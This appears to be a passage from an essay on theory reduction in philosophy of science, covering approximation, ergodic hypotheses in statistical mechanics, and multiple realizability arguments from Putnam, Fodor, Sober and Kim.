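Nickles also noticed that we can combine the two kinds of reduction by deducing T_t* from T_b and then using a limit to relate T_t* to T_t. For instance, as h/R goes to zero in the corrected law of falling bodies, the acceleration approaches g. Here the values approach those of T_t smoothly, which does not happen with every limit in physics.

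### How close is close enough?

Sarkar complained that "strong analogy" is too vague to define reduction. Any two theories are alike in some respects, and neither Schaffner nor Nagel gave a general rule for how much similarity is enough.

Butterfield replies that we should not expect or need such a rule, because in each case we can deduce that T_t is approximately true and calculate how good the approximation is. For example, Newton's theory implies that in any fall of less than 100 metres near the ground, the acceleration differs from g by less than 4 parts in 100,000. This is a strict deduction, and it also covers falls that nobody has timed, so it gives the engineer the assurance that Kemeny and Oppenheim's definition could not.

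I think this also answers most of Feyerabend's charge that approximation is subjective. The size of the error is objective, though whether it is small enough depends on the purpose. An error of 60 millionths of a second doesn't matter to someone timing a falling stone with a stopwatch. But modern gravimeters measure g to a few parts in a billion by timing an object as it falls about 20 centimetres. Over that distance g changes by about 60 parts in a billion, so their users have to correct Galileo's law.

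An error bound for one quantity is still a long way from a comparison of whole theories. The formula for momentum tells us nothing about gravity, which general relativity explains through the curvature of spacetime. Fletcher (2019), in *On the Reduction of General Relativity to Newtonian Gravitation*, compares the theories through the spacetimes that each allows. To do this he needs a topology on the collection of all spacetimes, a mathematical structure that determines when a sequence of them converges to another. (His title uses "reduction" in the physicists' direction.)

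More than one topology is available, and Fletcher shows that the choice corresponds to a choice of which observable quantities the older theory must approximate well. A simpler example is a series of larger and larger planets, all with the same surface gravity g. At any fixed height, such as 100 metres, the acceleration approaches g as the planets grow. But on every planet, the acceleration at a height equal to the planet's radius is only g/4. The series therefore converges to Galileo's law if we require agreement only up to some fixed height, but not if we require it at all heights at once.

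Physicists have looked for a single topology that is right for all purposes. Fletcher (2013), in *Similarity, Topology, and Physical Significance in Relativity Theory*, argues that the main candidates all run into difficulties, and suggests giving up the search. So even in its most precise form, the claim that one theory approximates another has to specify in which respects, as Butterfield does with his error bounds. This requirement isn't a reason to doubt the approximation.

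### One derivation or many

Rosaler thinks that some reductions need only one derivation to cover everything T_t describes, such as the reduction of Kepler's laws of planetary motion, where the same derivation from Newton's theory works for every planet. But he argues that one derivation can't be enough for classical and quantum mechanics.

He compares a block moving back and forth on a spring with an electric charge moving back and forth along a narrow tunnel through the centre of a uniformly charged sphere. If the masses and the strengths of the forces match, classical mechanics describes both systems with the same equation, but their quantum descriptions are very different. The potential energy in the classical equation also appears in the quantum equation for the charge, but not in the one for the block, because at the scale of atoms the forces in the spring vary wildly from place to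 place. For the block, physicists have to explain why these forces add up to a simple pull towards the centre. An explanation of why the classical equation works for the charge therefore doesn't explain why it works for the block.

Rosaler concludes that reduction should be local. He proposes that T_t reduces to T_b if T_b can account for each success of T_t separately. He uses "model" for a description of a particular system, with definite masses and forces. For every real system that a model in T_t describes accurately, T_b must have a model that describes it at least as accurately and explains why the T_t model works. Whether T_t reduces to T_b therefore depends partly on which systems T_t describes well, which scientists can learn only by experiment.

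This is closer to Nagel's view than it may seem, and Rosaler presents it as a version of the Nagel-Schaffner approach. Nagel always allowed auxiliary assumptions, and we can use different ones for the spring and the sphere. The greater difficulty is that nobody can carry out a separate derivation for every system. Physicists do it for a few systems and trust that derivations for the others would also work. Philosophers such as Nancy Cartwright and John Dupré deny that they would, and doubt, for instance, that quantum mechanics applies to large everyday objects.

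### Changes of meaning

Another of Feyerabend's objections concerns the meanings of scientific terms. Nagel held that the terms of T_t keep their meanings when it reduces to another theory, because the procedures of its own science fix those meanings. Feyerabend thought that a new general theory changes the meanings of old terms, including those that scientists use to report observations. One of his examples is impetus. Medieval physicists believed that someone who throws a stone gives it an impetus, an inner force that keeps it moving. The closest quantity in Newton's theory is momentum, but in that theory a stone needs no force to keep moving, so Feyerabend concluded that Newtonians cannot define impetus.

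Nagel criticized this view in 1970. He had already written in 1961 that an experimental law has "a life of its own" and does not depend on the survival of any theory that explains it. Galileo's law supports this claim, since people can test it with a ruler and a clock whether or not they accept Newton's theory.

Feyerabend's two objections also conflict with each other. Galileo's law contradicts Newton's theory only if "acceleration" means the same in both. If it doesn't, we need a bridge law to connect the two meanings, as in any heterogeneous reduction. A change of meaning therefore blocks a reduction only when no true bridge law is available. There may be none for impetus, as there is none for phlogiston, but then it is more natural to say that scientists replaced the old theory than that they reduced it.

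"New Wave" reductionists, including Paul Churchland, Clifford Hooker and John Bickle, tried to cover both outcomes without using bridge laws in the deduction. On their model, we build T_t* entirely in the vocabulary of T_b and deduce it from T_b alone. We then pair its terms with those of T_t and see how well the theories match. If they match closely, we can conclude that the things T_t describes are identical to things T_b describes, and if they match badly, we conclude that the things T_t describes don't exist. Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, argues that most of this was already in Schaffner's model. The new part is the requirement that the vocabulary of T_t contribute nothing to T_t*, and he thinks this misrepresents how theories develop. Geneticists arrived at the term "cistron", for example, by looking for a molecular structure that could play the role of Mendel's genes.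 Endicott also points out that if a close match shows that two properties are identical, then it also shows that the same things have both, which is a bridge law. Bickle answered that such identities are consequences of the reduction and not part of it. But if, as many philosophers believe, no such bridge laws connect psychology with neuroscience, then the match can't be close, and New Wave reductionists would have to conclude that beliefs and pains don't exist.

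## Statistical mechanics and the ergodic hypothesis

Whether T_t follows from T_b can also depend on what we include in T_t. One version of statistical mechanics follows from particle mechanics and a single definition. But many physicists add a hypothesis about how particles move over long periods, and mechanics doesn't imply it.

### Phase space and the energy surface

We need 6N numbers to describe the state of a gas of N particles, three for the position of each particle and three for its momentum. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of one point in a space with 6N dimensions, called phase space. As the particles move, this point traces a curve called its trajectory. For a weight that moves back and forth on a spring, phase space is a plane, with the position q on one axis and the momentum p on the other.

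The energy of the system is a function H of this point, called the Hamiltonian. It determines the motion, because each position changes at the rate ∂H/∂p and each momentum at the rate −∂H/∂q. In an isolated system the energy has a fixed value E, so the trajectory stays in the set of points where H = E. This set, called the energy surface, has 6N − 1 dimensions. For the weight on a spring, it is an ellipse.

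Statistical mechanics uses averages over the energy surface, so it needs a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each part of the surface. To describe equilibrium, the measure should be invariant, which means that a set of states keeps its size as the states evolve. By Liouville's theorem, ordinary volume in phase space is invariant. For example, when a particle moves freely along a line, states with more momentum move further, so a square of starting states slants into a parallelogram with the same area. The energy surface has no volume, though, so we can't use volume as the measure there, and surface area isn't generally invariant.

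The microcanonical measure solves this problem by weighting area by one over the gradient of the energy:

ω_E(A) = (1/Ω(E)) ∫_A dμ_E/|∇H|

Here A is a part of the surface, μ_E is surface area, and |∇H| is how steeply the energy rises as we move off the surface. The constant Ω(E) gives the whole surface a measure of 1. Cedeño-Pérez and López-Velázquez (2026), in *Invariant Measures in Hamiltonian Systems*, prove that this measure is invariant. Their proof uses the thin shell of states with energies between E and E + δ. The shell's thickness at each point is about δ/|∇H|, so ω_E(A) is proportional to the volume of the part of the shell next to A. By Liouville's theorem, this volume stays the same as the states evolve, and no state leaves the shell because each keeps its energy.

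For a weight on a spring with H = p²/2 + 2q² and E = 2, |∇H| is 4 at the turning point (q = 1, p = 0) and 2 at the midpoint (q = 0, p = 2). A short stretch of the ellipse at the turning point therefore has half the microcanonical measure of a stretch of the same length at the midpoint. By Hamilton's equations, |∇H| is also the speed of the point in phase space, so the system spends half as long on the stretch at the turning point. In this simple case, the microcanonical measure of any stretch is the fraction of time the system spends there.

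### Why one definition is enough

Butterfield and Isham count the microcanonical measure as definable if the logic of T_b includes calculus. Mechanics supplies H, the energy surface is the set of points where H = E, and the gradient consists of derivatives of H. Volume and area come from measure theory, which we can include along with calculus. (Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson considered a version of the example without measure theory.) So the formula for ω_E is an explicit definition, and the elementary statistical mechanics of an isolated system adds no other notion to mechanics.

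The phase average of a quantity is its average over the energy surface, weighted by ω_E. Given this definition, any statement about phase averages is shorthand for a statement about masses, forces and integrals, so T_t is a definitional extension of T_b in Butterfield's sense. We can use this T_t to calculate the phase average of a gas's pressure, but it doesn't imply that a pressure gauge will show that value.

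### Three versions of the hypothesis

A gauge takes much longer to respond than a molecule takes to rebound, so physicists have often treated its reading as an average over time. The ergodic hypothesis is supposed to explain why this time average equals the phase average. The name has covered three different statements about an isolated system:

1. Its trajectory passes through every point of the energy surface.
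2. Its trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point of the energy surface.
3. For every quantity that has a phase average, and for almost every starting state, the long-run time average equals the phase average.

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero.

The idea that the trajectory passes through every point goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann. In an early version, which *Nonequilibrium and Irreversibility* (2025) traces to his work of 1868, a molecule goes through all its possible states because it collides with other molecules. Gallavotti (2025), in *Ergodicity, KAM, FPUT*, describes the later version, in which the point representing the whole system visits every possible point. Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest, who examined Boltzmann's work in the early twentieth century, doubted that such systems exist. Such a system can't exist if its energy surface has more than one dimension.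 The trajectory over any one second is a smooth curve, which has no area. The whole trajectory consists of countably many such curves, so it has no area either and can't fill the surface.

Butterfield uses the weaker wording, that the state gets arbitrarily close to any point. The Ehrenfests called such motion quasi-ergodic. It doesn't guarantee equal averages, because a trajectory could visit every region and still spend too much time in some of them. In 1961 Hillel Furstenberg constructed an area-preserving transformation of a torus (the surface of a ring) for which every trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point, but time averages depend on the starting point.

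Mathematicians now use "ergodic" for systems with equal averages. George Birkhoff and John von Neumann laid the foundations in 1931 and 1932. Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues (2026), in *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics*, summarize their main results as two theorems. One is that time averages exist for almost every starting state. The other is that a system is ergodic if and only if its energy surface can't be divided into two invariant parts that both have positive measure. (A part is invariant if no trajectory enters or leaves it.)

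Given the first theorem, the second has a short proof. If there is such a division, the quantity that is 1 on one part and 0 on the other has a time average that is always 1 or 0, but its phase average lies in between. Conversely, if the time average of some quantity differs between trajectories, we can divide the surface into the states with higher averages and those with lower ones. This division is invariant because all the states on a trajectory share the same long-run average.

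Ergodicity also implies that almost every trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point, because the system spends a positive fraction of its time in any region of positive measure.

### Two oscillators

A system of two weights on separate springs, which never affect each other, is enough to show that mechanics doesn't imply any of these versions. If both weights have mass 1 and their frequencies are a and b, the total energy is

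H = H₁ + H₂ = (p₁² + a²q₁²)/2 + (p₂² + b²q₂²)/2

Each oscillator's energy is constant. If the total energy is 1 and the first oscillator starts with 0.9, the time average of H₁ is 0.9.

To find the phase average, let x₁ = aq₁ and x₂ = bq₂. This only multiplies volumes by a constant, so it doesn't change averages. The energy surface is now the sphere p₁² + x₁² + p₂² + x₂² = 2 in four dimensions. The gradient has the same length everywhere on it, so the microcanonical measure is area divided by total area. Swapping the oscillators leaves the sphere unchanged, so H₁ and H₂ have the same phase average. These averages add to 1, so each is 0.5.

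The time average of H₁ is therefore 90 per cent of the total energy, while its phase average is 50 per cent. The two averages would agree only if the oscillators started with equal energies, and such states have measure zero. The trajectory also never approaches states in which the first oscillator has only 10 per cent of the energy, so even the weaker wording fails.

Once we have defined the microcanonical measure, the ergodic hypothesis is a statement in the vocabulary of mechanics and calculus, and it is false of a system that obeys all the laws of mechanics. Definitions are conservative, so adding more of them will not make T_b imply the hypothesis.

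We could replace the microcanonical measure with one confined to the states in which H₁ = 0.9. If a/b is irrational, the motion is ergodic with respect to the uniform measure on those states. But we would then need a different measure for each way of dividing the energy, and the phase average would no longer depend on the total energy alone.

Butterfield and Isham remark in a note that the elementary theory fits experiments only if the particles don't interact. That condition is hard to reconcile with the ergodic hypothesis, because particles that never interact each keep their own energy, as the oscillators do.

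### When the parts interact

Real molecules interact, so perhaps the oscillators are a special case, and even a slight interaction would make them ergodic. Several physicists thought so. Boltzmann considered a particle that moves in a plane with a straight reflecting wall and is attracted to a centre by an inverse-square force. This motion is regular, but he argued that it would become ergodic if one added any small repulsion with a potential proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance from the centre. In 1923 Enrico Fermi argued that nearly all systems with interacting parts are ergodic. He built on Henri Poincaré's theorem that, under a typical small interaction, energy is the only conserved quantity that is an analytic (very smooth) function of the state.

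As Gallavotti explains, Boltzmann and Fermi both overlooked the possibility of conserved quantities that aren't smooth. In the 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov found that such quantities are common, and Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser completed the proof of what is now called the KAM theorem. The theorem starts from an integrable system, which has as many independent conserved quantities as position coordinates. Such a system moves on tori in phase space, each corresponding to one set of values for the conserved quantities. If the frequencies of the motion vary suitably with these values, most of the tori survive a sufficiently weak interaction and are only slightly deformed.

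Two pendulums joined by a very weak spring are an example, because a pendulum takes longer to complete a wider swing. The surviving tori have positive total measure. We can divide them into two groups, each with positive measure, and no trajectory passes from one group to the other, so the system isn't ergodic. Boltzmann's example fails for the same reason.

Fermi returned to the problem in the 1950s with John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou, who programmed the computer. They simulated a chain of up to 64 masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. With linear springs, the chain would have independent patterns of vibration, or modes, and each would keep its energy. The team put all the energy into the lowest mode and expected the nonlinearity to spread it evenly over the others. But even in long runs, the energy showed no tendency to even out. Gallavotti reports that mathematicians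 showed in 1971 that the KAM theorem applies to such chains when the number of masses is prime or a power of 2, and extended the result to all other numbers in 2006. Lucente and colleagues add that the chain behaves statistically when the nonlinearity is strong, but that how it reaches equilibrium is still an open problem.

Lawrence Markus and Kenneth Meyer proved in 1974 that typical smooth Hamiltonian systems with a compact phase space are neither integrable nor ergodic. Their proof concerns energies close to the minimum, where a system behaves almost like a set of independent oscillators, so it leaves open what happens in a hot gas. Paradela (2026), in *Non-local ergodic measures in symplectic dynamics*, contrasts two kinds of results. John Oxtoby and Ulam proved in 1941 that ergodicity is typical among volume-preserving transformations that need only be continuous. But among the smooth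 transformations that occur in mechanics, Michael Herman found systems in which no trajectory comes close to every point, even after any sufficiently small change. So even Butterfield's wording can fail in a way that a small interaction doesn't fix.

Outside the KAM tori, the motion may still be highly irregular. Paradela starts with two uncoupled systems, one chaotic and one with a stable equilibrium, and proves that a typical small interaction between them produces motion that is ergodic on a large, layered set of states. But the theorem uses a measure specific to that set, not the microcanonical measure.

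It is also unclear how much the KAM theorem matters for very large systems, because the known proofs require the interaction to be weaker the more particles there are. In *Kolmogorov invariant torus theorem for weakly interacting particles I*, Dolgopyat, Fayad and Paradela (2026) prove that tori can survive among infinitely many particles that all interact. However, the masses of these particles shrink exponentially, so the system is more like a sun with planets and asteroids than a gas. They also argue that we can't expect the tori to be abundant by the usual standard of volume.

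### Where mathematicians have proved ergodicity

The best-known examples are systems of hard balls that move freely and bounce off one another without losing energy. If two balls follow nearly the same path and strike a third at slightly different points, its curved surface sends them off in noticeably different directions. Repeated collisions magnify small differences very quickly, which makes regular motion hard to sustain.

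In 1963 Yakov Sinai conjectured that such systems are ergodic on a flat torus, a box in which a ball that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. Simányi (2015), in *Further Developments of Sinai's Ideas*, states the conjecture for two or more balls, with the obvious conserved quantities fixed. These include total momentum, since a flat torus has no walls to change it. Sinai and Leonid Bunimovich proved the conjecture for two discs in the early 1970s. Simányi recounts this in *Proof of the Boltzmann-Sinai Ergodic Hypothesis for Typical Hard Disk Systems*, which extends the result to typical systems with more discs. Simányi (2012), in *Singularities and nonhyperbolic manifolds do not coincide*, proved the conjecture for any number of balls in two or more dimensions.

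Ergodicity is harder to prove for ordinary boxes with walls. Smirnov (2026), in *First integrals of dense hard-ball gases*, cites a proof for only two balls in a rectangular box. For any number of balls, Smirnov proves that a conserved quantity that is polynomial in the momenta depends only on the total kinetic energy, provided that a chain of possible collisions connects all the balls. This condition is needed because two groups of balls that could never meet would each keep their own energy. It holds even in a channel too narrow for the balls to pass one another, since neighbours can still collide. Smirnov stresses that the result is much weaker than ergodicity. Inferring ergodicity from it would repeat the mistake of Boltzmann and Fermi, because it doesn't rule out more irregular conserved quantities.

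### Choosing which theories to compare

Butterfield admits that some versions of statistical mechanics include the ergodic hypothesis, and that it doesn't follow from general mechanics. He calls this "a case of swings and roundabouts", and concludes that we simply have to define T_b and T_t precisely. Here are some of the choices:

| T_b | T_t | Does T_t follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics of particles | Microcanonical measure | Yes, by definition |
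| Mechanics of particles | Microcanonical measure and ergodic hypothesis | No, because of the two oscillators |
| Mechanics of hard balls on a torus | The same, with total momentum fixed | Yes, by Simányi's theorem |

This is logically correct, but a critic can reply that it only moves the difficulty. We can always make a deduction succeed by removing the part of T_t that does not follow from T_b or, if auxiliary assumptions are unrestricted, by adding that part to T_b.

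I think the reply is a fair objection to some of these choices but not to others. The assumption that a gas consists of hard balls is a special hypothesis about its molecules, of the kind Nagel allowed. Physicists can test it in other ways, for instance by measuring viscosity, and ergodicity is a substantial theorem once we assume it. We could instead take real molecules, whose forces vary smoothly with distance, and simply assume that the gas is ergodic. This is a different kind of assumption, because the forces already determine whether the gas is ergodic. If it is, the assumption stands in for a proof that nobody has found, and if it isn't, the premises contradict each other. Either way, we haven't yet deduced the ergodic hypothesis from the mechanics of that gas.

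If we instead remove the hypothesis from T_t, the deduction succeeds, but we lose the explanation of why instruments show phase averages. Butterfield's choice is therefore satisfactory only if something else can supply that explanation.

### Whether statistical mechanics needs the hypothesis

John Earman and Miklós Rédei argued in 1996 that ergodicity can't explain the success of statistical mechanics, because physicists apply the theory successfully to many systems that aren't ergodic or that nobody has shown to be ergodic.

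Even a proof of ergodicity would explain less than it seems to, because ergodicity concerns averages over infinitely long times. Suppose we record only whether each of 100 molecules is in the left or right half of a box. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible arrangements. If the gas went through a trillion new arrangements every second, it would need about 40 billion years to go through them all, nearly three times the age of the universe. Pressure gauges settle much faster than that, so their readings must match phase averages for some reason other than the gas having explored its whole energy surface.

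One response is to weaken the hypothesis slightly. In 1998 Peter Vranas proposed that a system need only be epsilon-ergodic, meaning that its motion is ergodic on an invariant part of the energy surface that leaves out at most a small fraction ε. Roman Frigg and Charlotte Werndl later defended a similar view. If ε is 0.001 and a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, then for at least 99.9 per cent of starting states (by microcanonical measure) its time average is within 0.001 of its phase average. The weaker hypothesis allows for a few KAM tori. But the evidence that real gases are epsilon-ergodic comes largely from simulations, and general mechanics doesn't imply this hypothesis either, since the two oscillators violate it.

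Aleksandr Khinchin had taken a different approach in the 1940s, which Lucente and colleagues defend. He considered only systems with a very large number of particles N, and only quantities that are sums of one contribution from each particle, such as the total kinetic energy. He also allowed exceptions with a small positive measure, instead of requiring their measure to be zero. For systems whose energy is itself such a sum, he proved that

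Prob(|f̄ − ⟨f⟩| / |⟨f⟩| ≥ c₁N^(−1/4)) ≤ c₂N^(−1/4)

where f̄ is the time average of the quantity, ⟨f⟩ is its phase average, c₁ and c₂ are constants of ordinary size, and "Prob" refers to the microcanonical measure.

The exponents come from a three-step argument. A sum of many roughly independent contributions typically differs from its average by a fraction of about N^(−1/2). Averaging over time can't increase this typical difference, because the measure is invariant. Finally, at most about N^(−1/4) of the energy surface can have differences N^(1/4) times as large as the typical one, which makes them about N^(−1/4). For 10²⁴ particles, the time average is therefore within about a millionth of the phase average on all but about a millionth of the surface.

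This argument assumes nothing about the motion except that it leaves the measure invariant. The argument applies even to particles that never interact, where ergodicity fails most badly. Peter Mazur and Jan van der Linden later extended the result to particles with short-range forces.

Averaged over time, each oscillator's energy is half kinetic and half potential. The total kinetic energy of the two therefore has a time average of half the total energy, however they share it. Its phase average is also half the total energy, so the averages agree for this quantity even though the system isn't ergodic.

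In a system of many independent oscillators, the first half keep their initial share of the energy for ever, but as the number of oscillators grows, that share is close to 50 per cent for nearly all starting states. With two oscillators, the first has at least 90 per cent of the energy on a tenth of the energy surface. With 20 oscillators, the first ten have at least 90 per cent on only about four millionths of it.

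Lucente and colleagues tested the idea on two systems that are not ergodic. One was a chain of 1,000 masses joined by linear springs, started with only some of its modes in motion. Over a long run, the momentum of a single mass followed the bell-shaped curve that statistical mechanics predicts. The other was the Toda chain, which has nonlinear springs but is integrable. In a chain of 256 masses, the kinetic and potential energies of a short section, averaged over one long run, matched the predictions over the whole range of temperatures they tried.

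They acknowledge that the approach has limits. If the springs in a chain vary randomly in stiffness, each mode can be confined to a small part of the chain. The energy at one place then depends on only a few conserved quantities and may never reach its equilibrium value. Khinchin's theorem also doesn't cover rare starting states, such as those with all the energy in the lowest mode. Experimenters often prepare rare states, for example when they release a gas from one half of a box. Physicists need to know more about the motion to explain how the gas then spreads out. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) explains one example, the derivation of that equation from colliding spheres.

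For equilibrium, though, Khinchin's theorem gives Butterfield a better T_t than the microcanonical measure alone. T_t can include the claim that, in large systems of the right kind, time averages of sums are close to their phase averages except on a small part of the energy surface. Mechanics and calculus imply this claim without any assumption of ergodicity.

### From a measure to a probability

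The claim is useful only if we can ignore the exceptions, and their small measure is a reason to ignore them only if it means they are improbable. We can calculate that red sectors cover half of a dartboard, but it doesn't follow that half of the darts will land on red, since that also depends on who is throwing. Similarly, we can use mechanics to predict what will happen to a gas from any given starting state, but not how often gases start in that state.

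Butterfield and Isham allow for the view that the microcanonical measure is a distinctively probabilistic concept and merely applies to the same cases as its mechanical definition. On this view, the formula for ω_E is true by definition, but "the probability that the system is in A equals ω_E(A)" is a bridge law that could be false.

Cedeño-Pérez and López-Velázquez claim to have given statistical physics a sound foundation whether or not the ergodic hypothesis holds. They construct the microcanonical measure rigorously, prove that it is invariant, and recover the standard formulas for entropy and free energy from it. This addresses a concern of the mathematical physicist Barry Simon, who listed the ergodicity of realistic systems among the main open problems of his field because statistical mechanics seemed to depend on it. But invariance doesn't determine which measure gives the probabilities,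 since the measure confined to states of the two oscillators with H₁ = 0.9 is also invariant.

Ergodicity would help here. If a system is ergodic, the microcanonical measure is the only invariant probability measure that assigns zero to every set with zero area. For almost every starting state, the measure of a region also equals the fraction of time the system spends there, so it is natural to use it as the probability of finding the system in that region at a randomly chosen time.

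But "almost every" again refers to the microcanonical measure. Hard balls in a box could bounce forever between two opposite walls, along parallel lines, without touching one another. Such states have measure zero, but the laws of mechanics permit them. We have to assume that sets of measure zero are improbable to set these states aside. Khinchin's approach requires the stronger assumption that sets of small measure are improbable.

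Both approaches therefore need a premise about probability that mechanics doesn't supply. Nagel's derivation of the Boyle-Charles law openly assumed that a molecule is equally likely to occupy any phase-cell. The success of statistical mechanics is good evidence that such premises hold for ordinary gases, but they need not hold for every system. An experimenter who always gives the first oscillator 90 per cent of the energy makes the bridge law false without breaking any law of mechanics.

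## Properties realized in many different ways

Nagel's postulate links temperature to molecular energy, but only in ideal gases. In a solid, atoms vibrate about fixed positions, and much of their energy is potential. The radiation inside an empty oven contains no molecules, yet it reaches the temperature of the walls. Doubling the absolute temperature doubles the energy of an ideal gas of single atoms in a closed container, but it multiplies the energy of the radiation by sixteen. The philosopher of physics Lawrence Sklar drew attention to this variety.

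Philosophers call a property multiply realizable if things can have it by virtue of many different lower-level properties, which are its realizers. Their favourite example is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* suggests as its realizers brain states in mammals, electronic states in suitably programmed computers and "green slime states" in extraterrestrials. Hilary Putnam, who introduced the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967, argued that anyone who identifies pain with a physical state has to find one that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in.

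Many philosophers have concluded that sciences such as psychology and economics don't reduce to physics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some properties in T_t have many unlike realizers.
2. Therefore, any definition of such a property in T_b's vocabulary is a long disjunction, "A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ".
3. Such a disjunction cannot figure in explanations or laws.
4. Therefore, T_t does not reduce to T_b.

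The last step assumes that reduction involves more than deduction, since a definitional extension allows definitions of any length and form. But Nagel also wanted T_b to explain T_t, so the argument is a problem for his account if the third premise is true. Putnam defended that premise for explanations, and Jerry Fodor for laws.

### Putnam's peg

Putnam imagines a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch on each side. A rigid cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides passes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why, since each face of the peg is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Putnam grants that it may also be possible to deduce that the peg will not go through the round hole from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. But he thinks this deduction would be a terrible explanation, if it were one at all, because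 it would bury the relevant facts in irrelevant detail. The geometrical explanation is better because it is more general, and applies equally to pegs of wood and steel.

In an early reply, *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg pointed out that the example leaves reduction unharmed if reduction requires only derivability. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, argues that the calculation about particles also explains what happens, though it may give more detail than we want. By contrast, someone who said that the peg fits the square hole because it is green would be wrong about the cause.

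One could object that the particles are as irrelevant as the colour, because a peg of the same shape made of different particles would have behaved in the same way. But to show that only the shape matters, we would also have to ask what would happen if the shape were different and the particles stayed exactly as they are. That situation is impossible, so Sober doubts that the comparison can show that the shape is a cause and the particles are not.

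He also imagines that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, and that lung cancer develops in 20 per cent of smokers who inhale the first and 5 per cent of those who inhale the second. If a third of smokers inhale the first, 10 per cent of all smokers get the disease. This figure is more general, but a doctor who knows which carcinogen a patient inhaled can estimate that patient's risk better. The general figure would also change if cigarette makers switched ingredients.

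Sober concludes that an explanation can be good because it is general or because it is detailed, and that preferring one kind to the other is a matter of taste. This slightly understates Putnam's point, because the better explanation often depends on the question. Someone who wonders whether a steel peg would also fit needs the geometrical explanation. But Putnam needed the stronger claim that the detailed explanation is always bad, and the example of smoking counts against that.

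### Fodor's money

*Special Sciences* (Fodor 1974) discusses Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people keep that one and spend the other. Fodor accepts that every payment is a physical event. But people pay with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills or by signing cheques, so a physical description of all payments would be "wildly disjunctive". For the bridge law to be a law, the description must also cover every kind of money that people could have used. Fodor expects the same problem in psychology, especially if machines can have the same psychology as organisms, because engineers could build such machines out of practically anything.

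Fodor holds that laws connect natural kinds, which are roughly the classes that a science's laws are about, though he admits that this definition is circular. A disjunction of two kinds need not be a kind. For example, it is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat. It follows that if sunlight falls on green plants or there is friction, then carbohydrates or heat will be produced. Fodor agrees that this is true but denies that it is a law.

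So Fodor does not object to the deduction itself. He even recommends bridge statements that are true but are not laws, partly because they allow for exceptions. Generalizations in psychology and economics usually have exceptions, but he assumes that the laws of basic physics have none. If each realizer works through its own mechanism, some may fail to produce the usual effect without violating any law of physics.

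### A deduction that contains "or"

Mechanical clocks lose time when they get warmer, unless their makers have added something to compensate. Let us suppose that there are only two kinds, pendulum clocks and clocks with a balance wheel, which a spring turns back and forth. We can then deduce the generalization case by case:

1. Something is a mechanical clock if and only if it is a pendulum clock or a balance-wheel clock.
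2. When a pendulum clock gets warmer, its rod lengthens. A pendulum of length L takes a time 2π√(L/g) to swing back and forth, so the clock loses time.
3. When a balance-wheel clock gets warmer, its wheel expands and its spring becomes less stiff. The wheel takes a time 2π√(I/κ) to turn back and forth, where I is its moment of inertia and κ is the stiffness of the spring. I rises and κ falls, so the clock loses time.
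4. Therefore, when a mechanical clock gets warmer, it loses time.

The definition is disjunctive, but the deduction is valid, and anyone who follows it learns why each kind of clock slows down. From the properties of the metals, we can also calculate by how much. If the temperature rises by ten degrees, a clock with a steel pendulum loses about five seconds a day, while an old watch with a steel spring and a brass wheel loses about two minutes.

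Sober sets out the same pattern of deduction for any number of realizers and asks why it should fail to explain the law. If the premises are necessary as a matter of natural law, the conclusion is too. He also questions the claim that laws can't be disjunctive. At normal pressure, water boils above 100 °C, which means it boils at 101 °C, at 102 °C and so on. Water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas the clocks slow down by different processes, but Sober doesn't see why that should matter. Fodor conceded that his view of laws was "not strictly mandatory", and warned that anyone who rejected it would need a new account of natural kinds. Sober replies that this would be inconvenient but wouldn't be evidence that Fodor is right.

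Some philosophers object that a list of realizers may never be complete. If our definition leaves out a third kind of clock, it is false, and the deduction tells us nothing about clocks of that kind. However, the fault then lies in the missing case and not in the word "or". If the list is finite and we merely don't know all of it, a reduction is still possible in principle. (Infinite lists raise the question of supervenience.)

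Butterfield considers Sober's reply decisive. He accepts that it conflicts with Nagel's view that a definition must play a role in T_b, at least if the reason for that view is that disjunctive definitions can't explain anything.

### Separate reductions for separate realizers

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) agrees with Fodor that some disjunctions are unfit for laws, but he thinks this is a problem for psychology. He compares pain to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none that nephrite is, so they can't treat "jade is green" as a well-confirmed law.

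Similarly, experiments might show that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Kim thinks this would give us no reason to expect the same of Martians with very different brains. He also questions whether Fodor's view is consistent. If being in pain is lawfully equivalent to being in one of several dissimilar physical states, it is hard to see how pain could be suitable for use in laws if the disjunction of those states isn't.

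Kim's alternative is to reduce psychology separately for each kind of creature, using restricted bridge laws:

if x is human, then x is in pain if and only if x is in state N_h

Here N_h is some state of the human nervous system, and reptiles and Martians would have their own bridge laws. We could then deduce the laws of human psychology from human neuroscience without a disjunction. Even a species may be too broad a class, since brains differ from person to person and change with age or injury. In that case Kim would use narrower classes, in the extreme case one for each individual.

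The drawback is that psychology no longer has a single subject matter. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, likewise holds that if psychological terms name multiply realized functional properties, then humans, apes, Martians and robots need different psychologies. Kim also accepts that pain might not be a real kind, although we would keep the concept. Ned Block asked what dog and human pains have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answers that they have similar causes and effects, and that anyone who defines pain this way can't demand more.

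McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, denies that multiple realization disqualifies psychological kinds from science, and Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, argues that much, but not all, of the case against reductionism survives Kim's criticism. Sober thinks local and global reduction answer different questions. If psychologists use pain in general to explain something, reducing human pain leaves part of psychology unreduced.

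### Why unlike systems behave alike

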